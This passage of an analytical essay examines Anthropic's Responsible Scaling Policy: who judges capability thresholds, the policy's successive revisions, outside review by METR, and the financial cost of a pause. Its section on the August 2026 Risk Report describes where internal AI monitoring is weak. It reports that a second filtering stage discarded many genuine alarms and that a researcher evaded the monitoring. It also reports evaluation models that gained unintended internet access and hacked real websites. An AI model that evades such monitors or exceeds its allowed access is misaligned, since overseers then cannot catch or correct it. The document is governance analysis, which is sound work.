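Neither duty to delay applies until Anthropic concludes that one of its models has crossed the automated R&D threshold or is about to. If it concludes otherwise, it can continue without breaking or amending the policy. Even with a highly capable model and a clear lead, it can end a delay by concluding that it has a strong argument for the model's safety. Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends heavily on who draws these conclusions and whether anyone can overrule them.

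### From draft to decision

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks outsiders it trusts for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will train or release. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

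The directors and trustees can therefore see whether staff objected, but they normally see this only after the two executives have decided, and they have no vote. Anthropic makes an exception only for decisions in which marginal risk plays a "major role". Nobody is specifically assigned to decide whether the role was major, but the RSO settles questions of interpretation, so the executives who might need approval probably also decide whether they need it.

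This arrangement gives the executives an incentive to assess the risk as low. If they find that the risk from Anthropic's models is low, their own approval is enough. If they find that the risk is high but that rivals would cause most of it anyway, they need two more bodies to agree.

### Claude Opus 4: acting on a doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It was unsure because it could not show, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 would give an amateur little help with a biological weapon.

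The policy then required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 unless it could make the case that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. But the same two executives judged whether that case was good enough. They could have read the ambiguous test results favourably but did not.

Preparation made this choice easier. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 protections against misuse, with four layers:

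- checks on which customers may have looser restrictions
- AI filters that screen requests and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring that looks for suspicious conversations afterwards
- a procedure for quickly fixing newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's protections

These protections were ready by May, so Anthropic could act on the doubt without a delay. The Opus 4 decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't settle every doubt in their own favour, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if acting on a doubt meant a delay of months.

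Deciding that a model needs safeguards is also easier than making sure they are always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and the company knows who they are, so the danger was probably much lower than if the filters had failed for customers. But executives who approve safeguards are judging a design, and the gap shows that an approved design may not be applied to every chat.

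### Claude Opus 4.6: relying on a staff survey

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

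Opus 4.6 had already reached the top score on most tests of how well a model works on its own, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give accurate answers in surveys like this. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

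In a survey of 16 people, each answer makes up about 6% of the result. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do a junior colleague's job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If METR (2026) had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. So Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion, but without enough evidence. METR published its review in May, about three months after the determination, which was too late to affect the release.

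Anthropic handled this doubt differently from the one about Opus 4. It decided that the model was below the threshold, then did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. The old policy called for a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic instead published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy. The decision about the threshold therefore changed little about Anthropic's precautions, but it meant the company did not have to announce that its model could replace a junior researcher.

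### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models and activities up to 15 July. Anthropic had no plans to release the most capable model in the report, which it calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, tasks carried out by AI agents, and generating data.

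Anthropic concluded that it had not met the automated R&D threshold. To judge whether a model could replace its researchers, it used a test called CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. If each new model improved on the last by as much as Model 2 improved on Mythos Preview, the third would pass 85%.

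The other way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought its models were speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would have leaned towards "medium".

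Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discussed marginal risk as well as absolute risk. But it rated absolute risk, and a company that rates its risk as low has little need to argue that its rivals would cause the danger anyway. The executives therefore probably didn't need approval from the board or the Trust.

Anthropic's conclusions about sabotage depend partly on whether it would notice a model misbehaving inside the company. AI monitors read a large share of what its models do for staff, and a second stage cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of the cases Anthropic measured, that stage also discarded most of the genuine alarms. People then read roughly 50 of the remaining records each week.

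Mowshowitz doubts this is enough. In Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it searched its old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic also got around its monitoring with modest effort. METR (2026) still thought this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the planning.

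As a precaution, Anthropic first tried Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. But its review before internal use is much shorter than the one for a Risk Report. It consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. The most thorough review therefore comes after internal use has begun, even though internal use may pose the greatest danger.

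### An estimate of 1.97

METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

METR had seen the private version of the report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. Zinner reported that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just below the threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

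These views are compatible because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. Its example of a doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in a year, while the runaway progress that worries it most would be a gain of 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold.

METR also studied more broadly how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main estimate that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, interpreted it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

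With this much uncertainty, nobody can tell whether 1.97 is really above or below 2, so the policy's rule for unclear cases matters a lot. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed if it wasn't sure. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has met the threshold only "if we determine" that it has. The old threshold for dramatic acceleration was worded differently, but if Anthropic had applied the old burden of proof to the July evidence, it would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

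Anthropic settled a doubt about weapons in a similar way when it assessed Mythos 5. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic announced to investors that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced this, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Anthropic then based its judgment on what it expects from future models, which may help with that problem. But it has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them, and Zinner points out that it hasn't said which future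 models it means.

### What outsiders can do

Anthropic must get an external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning that it omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is, so the company can avoid both the compulsory review and the duties to delay by concluding that its models are not highly capable.

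It is unclear whether the November announcement changed this, since it was about future models.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report. When Anthropic published the August report, the Trust had not demanded one. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

| Who checks | When | Power over the decision |
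|---|---|---|
| Employees who comment on the draft | Before the decision | None, but the board and the Trust see their comments |
| Board and Trust | Normally after the decision | They must approve the Risk Report only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| External reviewers | Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report | None |
| Embedded evaluators | While they work inside the company | None |

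An external reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. By then, the two executives have normally decided. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Even then, the reviewer could only advise. Anthropic also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that firm does not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right.

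Under the policy, external reviewers may publish anything as long as they protect confidential information. METR had less freedom in practice when it wrote a short review of the August report's misalignment section, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

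For the November study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence instead of Anthropic's.

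Embedded evaluators could find problems earlier. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. They would have about as much access as its own risk assessment teams, and would check safety practices, report incidents and track how much of the company's research is done by AI. These tasks don't include approving a model, so an evaluator who thought a training run was too dangerous could object inside the company and perhaps in public, but couldn't stop it.

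### Would another judge decide differently?

Some of METR's findings fit the critics' worry that Anthropic's leaders will sincerely talk themselves out of a pause. Two of the faults it found, the missing survey answer and the understated acceleration, made Anthropic's models look safer or progress look slower.

Anthropic had found a similar fault itself in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model can seem weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

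If such faults were equally likely to point either way, all three would make Anthropic look good one time in eight. Reviewers also look hardest for mistakes that hide danger, so the three faults are only weak evidence of bias. The Opus 4 decision, the sabotage reports and the higher risk rating in August are evidence against bias, because Anthropic could have been less cautious in each case. But none of them required it to stop.

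Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to ignore or rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, but wants the company to obey its thresholds even when it thinks a crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find excuses.

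Handing the decision to outsiders would reduce the conflict of interest, but few of them have the information they need. Even with unusually good access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low in February and low in July. If METR had been able to block Anthropic in July, it might well have let the company continue, since most of its relevant researchers leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

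A rule that treated doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed as a crossing would have been more likely to change the result. Even then, Anthropic would have had to delay only if its competitors were far behind or well protected. But if the August report was significantly redacted, the rule would have required an external review.

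## Changes made to the policy as thresholds came near

Anthropic judges whether its models have crossed a threshold, and it can also change the threshold or the requirements that crossing it triggers. It has revised the policy eight times since September 2023. Critics say the company loosens rules just before they would become burdensome. Zvi writes, more mildly, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

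Anthropic keeps a change log in the policy, which gives most of the reasons below.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (15 October 2024) | Replaces fixed tests with a written case that a model is safely below each threshold; tests every six months instead of three | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left little time to improve them |
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance; adds a second weapons threshold | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
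| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Replaces the duty to pause with duties that depend on competitors | Stopping alone could make the world less safe |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Redefines the automated R&D threshold; states the freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
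| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | None stated |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Rewrites the higher weapons threshold | To follow the threat more closely |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Narrows the automated R&D threshold; changes who sees full Risk Reports | The threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement |

### October 2024: rules Anthropic had already missed

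When Anthropic replaced the first policy, it reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own without first amending the policy, which on one reading was required. In one field, it had not designed its tests to give the promised sixfold margin between a warning and real danger.

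Each time, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it was already doing. It doubled the testing interval, stopped naming particular tests and dropped the sixfold margin. It argued that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet predict margins like this with confidence. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic also had little to evade when it made these changes, because no model would need ASL-3 for another seven months.

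Version 2.0 also removed an automatic trigger. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, this ability would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the level it originally chose was not dangerous enough to need ASL-3. But version 2.0 tightened the policy in another way, by shifting the burden of proof to Anthropic.

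### March 2025: planning one level ahead

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The definition was to include both the dangerous abilities and the tests that would give warning of them. This was sensible, because a company that builds a model at one level ought to know how it would recognise the next.

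Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, when it was nearly due. It had judged that its current model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the lower weapons threshold, but expected future models to approach or cross that threshold soon. After launching Sonnet, it decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections whether or not tests showed they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, came out about seven weeks after Anthropic dropped the promise.

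Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about levels is fair, since a model might be close to one threshold in biology and far from another in AI research. But Anthropic could have kept the useful part of the promise by agreeing to write the tests for each higher threshold before training a model that might approach it.

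In the same revision, Anthropic did add a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and it split its AI research threshold in two. Before releasing Opus 4, it checked the model against the higher thresholds and concluded that it did not need ASL-4. Anthropic had therefore defined the higher thresholds, but not the safeguards it would need if a model reached them.

Anthropic also could have been more open about this change. It stated plainly in the change log that it had given up the old promise, but mentioned only the replacement in the summary on its website. When Obsolete asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, since changes need board approval.

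### May 2025: which insiders count

Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by most insiders. Version 2.1 of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion to any insider who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

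Anthropic argued that this change made little difference to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The lower weapons threshold concerns many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen if someone finds a reliable way around its filters than if an employee steals it. The lower research threshold concerns a model that sabotages work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

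The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A thief could publish or sell the weights, and large numbers of people would then have a model without safeguards. A less careful company could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up without knowing how many employees the new exclusion covers. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic intended to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access approved by a colleague. That is good practice, but the standard wouldn't require protection against anyone entitled to request such access. It still covered organised criminals and corporate spies, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Protections that don't have to withstand an employee with access may also be weak against a hacker who has that employee's login.

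If the protections ready in May already met the March wording, Anthropic could have launched without the change. Otherwise, it would have needed interim measures or a delay. Its stated reasons for the change are about how much the risk matters, so they don't show whether the company met the old standard.

The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic launched a major model every 100 days and picked the dates of its eight revisions at random, each revision would have an 8% chance of falling in the eight days before a launch. The chance that at least one did would be about 49%. The subject of the revision is more suspicious, because Anthropic relaxed the standard it was about to apply for the first time.

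### February 2026: two weeks after the warning

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. On 24 February it published version 3.0, which no longer had a threshold for that ability.

The timing of the rewrite is less troubling than it looks, because crossing the junior-researcher threshold would not have required a pause under version 2.2. It called for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. A pause would have been required only at the next thresholds, for dramatically faster AI progress or for help to state weapons programmes, and only if the stronger safeguards weren't ready. Staff had been discussing something like version 3 since January 2025, so the difficulty of judging Opus 4.6 can't have prompted the rewrite.

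Anthropic did lose an early warning. Williams and Freund point out that it merged the two research thresholds into one, set at about the level of the higher, and that it no longer had to write the case about misalignment. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that it might be sensible to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements, although it had just removed a threshold of that kind.

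Anthropic more or less agrees with the larger charge, that it dropped the duty to pause before that duty could apply. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said it was choosing to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It changed its requirements because it had concluded that it might later be unable to meet them.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic chose the best of three options when it dropped its duty to pause and said so. It could have kept the duty and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the duty and used the exception for reckless rivals, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so they felt Anthropic was giving up less than others believed.

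### Doubling the rate of progress

The automated R&D threshold decides when version 3's duties to delay can apply, and Anthropic has changed its definition twice since February 2026.

The definition began as the higher research threshold in version 2.2. A model would cross it if AI made as much progress in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that one such average year had brought a 35-fold gain, the product of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two such years in one would bring a gain of roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 kept the historical comparison and defined the threshold by whether a model "could compress" two years of progress into one.

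Some readers took this to mean doubling how much AI's abilities improve in a year, and others thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), that it meant the first. In its example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, or 9-fold together, and doubling that progress produces an 81-fold gain.

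Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone wouldn't meet the threshold. Suppose AI helps researchers improve algorithms 9-fold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still grows threefold. Total progress is then 27-fold, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. If computing power grew no faster, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to meet the threshold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress.

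In April Anthropic also changed the baseline for comparing progress from 2018 to 2024 to what would now happen without much help from AI. This would make the threshold easier to reach if progress from other sources had slowed. Anthropic added a second way to reach the threshold, which applies if models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost. The April revision therefore partly tightened the policy.

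In July Anthropic added a condition. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was helping much. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even faster progress, whereas in April this only had to be possible.

The cases below are invented. They assume that AI probably caused the gains and that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

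| Fastest yearly gain before AI helped | Yearly gain now without AI | Actual yearly gain now | April definition | July definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Met | Met |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Met | Not met |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold | Met | Not met |

In the second row, which is the case Anthropic discusses in its change log, AI has made up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, so the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic says this shouldn't count because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and progress may stay steady if the two effects keep cancelling out. That explanation doesn't cover the third row, where progress has accelerated to one and a half times its old pace but still doesn't meet the July definition.

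Anthropic's reason makes sense if the only danger is runaway progress, but models that do most of the research also have more chances to tamper with their successors, even when the overall pace is steady. Replacing the entire research staff with AI would still meet the threshold, so the edit matters most when AI does much, but not all, of the work.

### What Amodei said in September

In July, Anthropic narrowed its definition of dramatic acceleration. Two months later, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, so by his account the acceleration began at about the time of the edit.

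The two statements are compatible. Amodei was describing a faster overall pace, and the change log rules out a steady or slowing one. He also gave no figure, and progress at one and a half times its old speed could feel drastically faster.

The timing is still uncomfortable, because the edit took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, which METR considered a close call. Whether the April wording would have changed the result depends on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

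But Anthropic may not have known in early July that progress was speeding up, since it later admitted that it didn't notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. In November, only four months after making the threshold harder to meet, it told investors that it had met it. If the July edit was meant to keep Anthropic from ever crossing the threshold, it didn't work for long. Anthropic also had less reason to avoid crossing it by then, because under version 3 doing so doesn't by itself require a delay.

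### The weapons threshold of May 2026

In version 3.1, a model crossed the higher weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model crosses it if it could stand in for a world-leading specialist in making weapons that might do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic thus lowered the potential damage required to cross the threshold but raised the level of help required.

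The higher standard for help may have decided whether Claude Mythos 5, a close case, crossed this threshold. Anthropic judged that it had not, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That description is very close to the wording Anthropic had removed. Under the April definition, Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold if the weapons could do damage on the larger scale.

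Anthropic may well be right that the new wording describes the threat better, because a shortage of experts is a more definite obstacle than a shortage of help. Crossing this threshold doesn't trigger a delay under either version, so the rewording can't have saved Anthropic from a required pause.

### Changes that tightened the policy

Version 3.2 gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review and requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. In March 2026 Anthropic published rules that gave staff more ways to report a possible breach of the policy and let them ask informally whether something might be a breach.

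Version 3.4 tightened one disclosure rule and loosened another. It requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, which Anthropic was already doing. But it also lets Anthropic show the full report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share with a fast-growing workforce.

Anthropic also promises to try not to weaken the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This directly addresses the charge of evasion, but it covers only the roadmap's non-binding goals. The policy has no similar promise about its thresholds or duties to delay.

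### Learning or evasion

Anthropic says it made most of these revisions because it found, after using the rules, that they were badly designed. Critics say it changed rules it didn't want to obey. Under either explanation, we would expect a burst of revisions as models approach a threshold, since a vague or overly strict rule causes little trouble until then.

The content of the changes better distinguishes a company that is learning from one that is evading its rules. A company that is learning should sometimes find a rule too weak and tighten it, even if this might delay a model. When it drops a protection, it should add another that does the same job. A company evading its rules would loosen the ones that might stop it and tighten mainly the ones that can't.

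The longer testing interval and the April clarification fit well with the idea that Anthropic was learning. So does the burden of proof that Anthropic took on in October 2024, because it made a demanding upgrade more likely and later led to ASL-3 for Opus 4. The new weapons threshold of March 2025 also fits, since it required safeguards that Anthropic hadn't built.

Of all the changes, the insider exclusion looks most like evasion. Anthropic loosened a standard days before having to meet it, put nothing in its place, and gave a reason it could have given months earlier. The dropped promise about ASL-4 is a milder case because Anthropic partly replaced it. Neither change proves that Anthropic was knowingly escaping a rule it would otherwise have broken.

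The two explanations are hard to separate for the February rewrite, because Anthropic says it learned, among other things, that obeying the old policy might require too much sacrifice for too little benefit. Anthropic may be right, but a rule meant to hold even when stopping requires a large sacrifice has failed if the company removes it after working out how large the sacrifice would be.

Since that rewrite, the clear tightenings have been to disclosure, review and reporting, which can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run. This is closer to what we would expect from evasion, though it could also come from honest people who notice a rule's faults mostly when it gets in their way. An earlier research threshold with real requirements would be good evidence that Anthropic also tightens the policy in response to what it learns. Anthropic has said since February 2026 that such a threshold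 might be sensible, but it has revised the policy four times since then without adding one.

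## What a pause would cost: investors, compute contracts and revenue

Anthropic gave up its duty to pause partly because obeying it might have required too large a sacrifice. Outsiders had little evidence for judging the size of that sacrifice until 26 October 2026, when the company published the prospectus for its share sale, which included its accounts and a long list of business risks. The figures suggest that Anthropic can easily afford a pause of a few weeks. It could also survive a pause of many months, but it might lose tens of billions of dollars in sales while most of its bills stayed the same.

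### Sales that customers can cut quickly

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. The company had taken in $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

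The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed two expenses in its amended prospectus: $5.0 billion for compute (computing power) under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

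About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can use less, or leave, with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers were contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly eight weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate. If Claude became worse than its rivals, or disappeared, Anthropic's revenue could fall within days.

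### Bills that would keep arriving

Anthropic's own commitments are much larger and firmer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the first version of the prospectus. A week later Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and the final figure was $900.9 billion (*Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, EconoTimes, 2026).

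Anthropic will pay these totals over about two decades, so they are less alarming than they look. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors, reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. That is $1.3 billion a week, about the same as Anthropic's weekly revenue. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, so payments after the first year would average roughly $115 billion a year through 2030.

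Anthropic could cancel only some of this. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying that about $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights, or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money. But only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so about 94% of the first year's bills are firm. Some of the conditions also depend on the suppliers, so they would not help Anthropic leave a contract if it decided to pause.

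The most flexible large contracts are with SpaceX, which will supply about $3.1 billion of compute a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Anthropic therefore couldn't stop paying before early April, and a six-week pause that began in January would be over by then.

### Amazon and Google as owners and suppliers

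*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google held 13.4%. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon would hold 23.6% if an ownership cap didn't stop it from converting all its loans into shares.

Both companies also sell Anthropic much of its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $121.3 billion of cloud services from Google, and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon and Google would therefore still receive large payments during a pause, but their shares might lose value. Google would probably also gain some of the customers Anthropic lost, because its Gemini models compete with Claude.

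Google and Amazon can put pressure on Anthropic without having a vote. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic must also reach milestones to receive some of Amazon's money. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so we can't tell how long a pause would have to last before Anthropic missed one. If it missed one, it could lose access to Google's money just when its sales were weak.

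Google and the chip company Broadcom have also agreed to bear part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying for certain computing projects, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains. The guarantees lower the cost of building data centres for a young company, and they give two of Anthropic's most important suppliers another reason to want its income to keep growing.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety delays

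Anthropic warned prospective investors that safety could cost them money. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It added that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than its competitors' and affect its revenue growth. These disclosures make it harder for shareholders who object to a later delay to claim they weren't warned.

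But Anthropic also told them that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its compute. The two statements are consistent as long as safety delays are short. If a delay lasted long enough to stop the company's growth, its managers would have to fail to meet one of the expectations they had set.

Mowshowitz paraphrases the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps in Amodei's plan, including slowing down, only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic delayed training without waiting for its rivals. Either the paraphrase was too strong, or Anthropic doesn't count a delay of several weeks as the kind of slowdown the rest of the industry would have to join.

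Mowshowitz also concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This is again a critic's summary, but some of Anthropic's own words point in the same direction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research".

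If Mowshowitz is right, a pause in internal use might be the most expensive kind in the long run, though it would barely affect the next quarter's revenue. Anthropic's researchers would have to do more of their work, including safety work, without the newest model.

Continuing could be expensive too. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A shareholder who believed this would want the company to pause in some circumstances, even if they cared only about money. But shareholders would bear the cost of a pause, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares.

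### The cost of three pauses

The estimates below use third-quarter figures, so they will be too low if Anthropic's sales have grown since. The other assumptions are invented, so the estimates are mainly useful for showing which kinds of loss matter.

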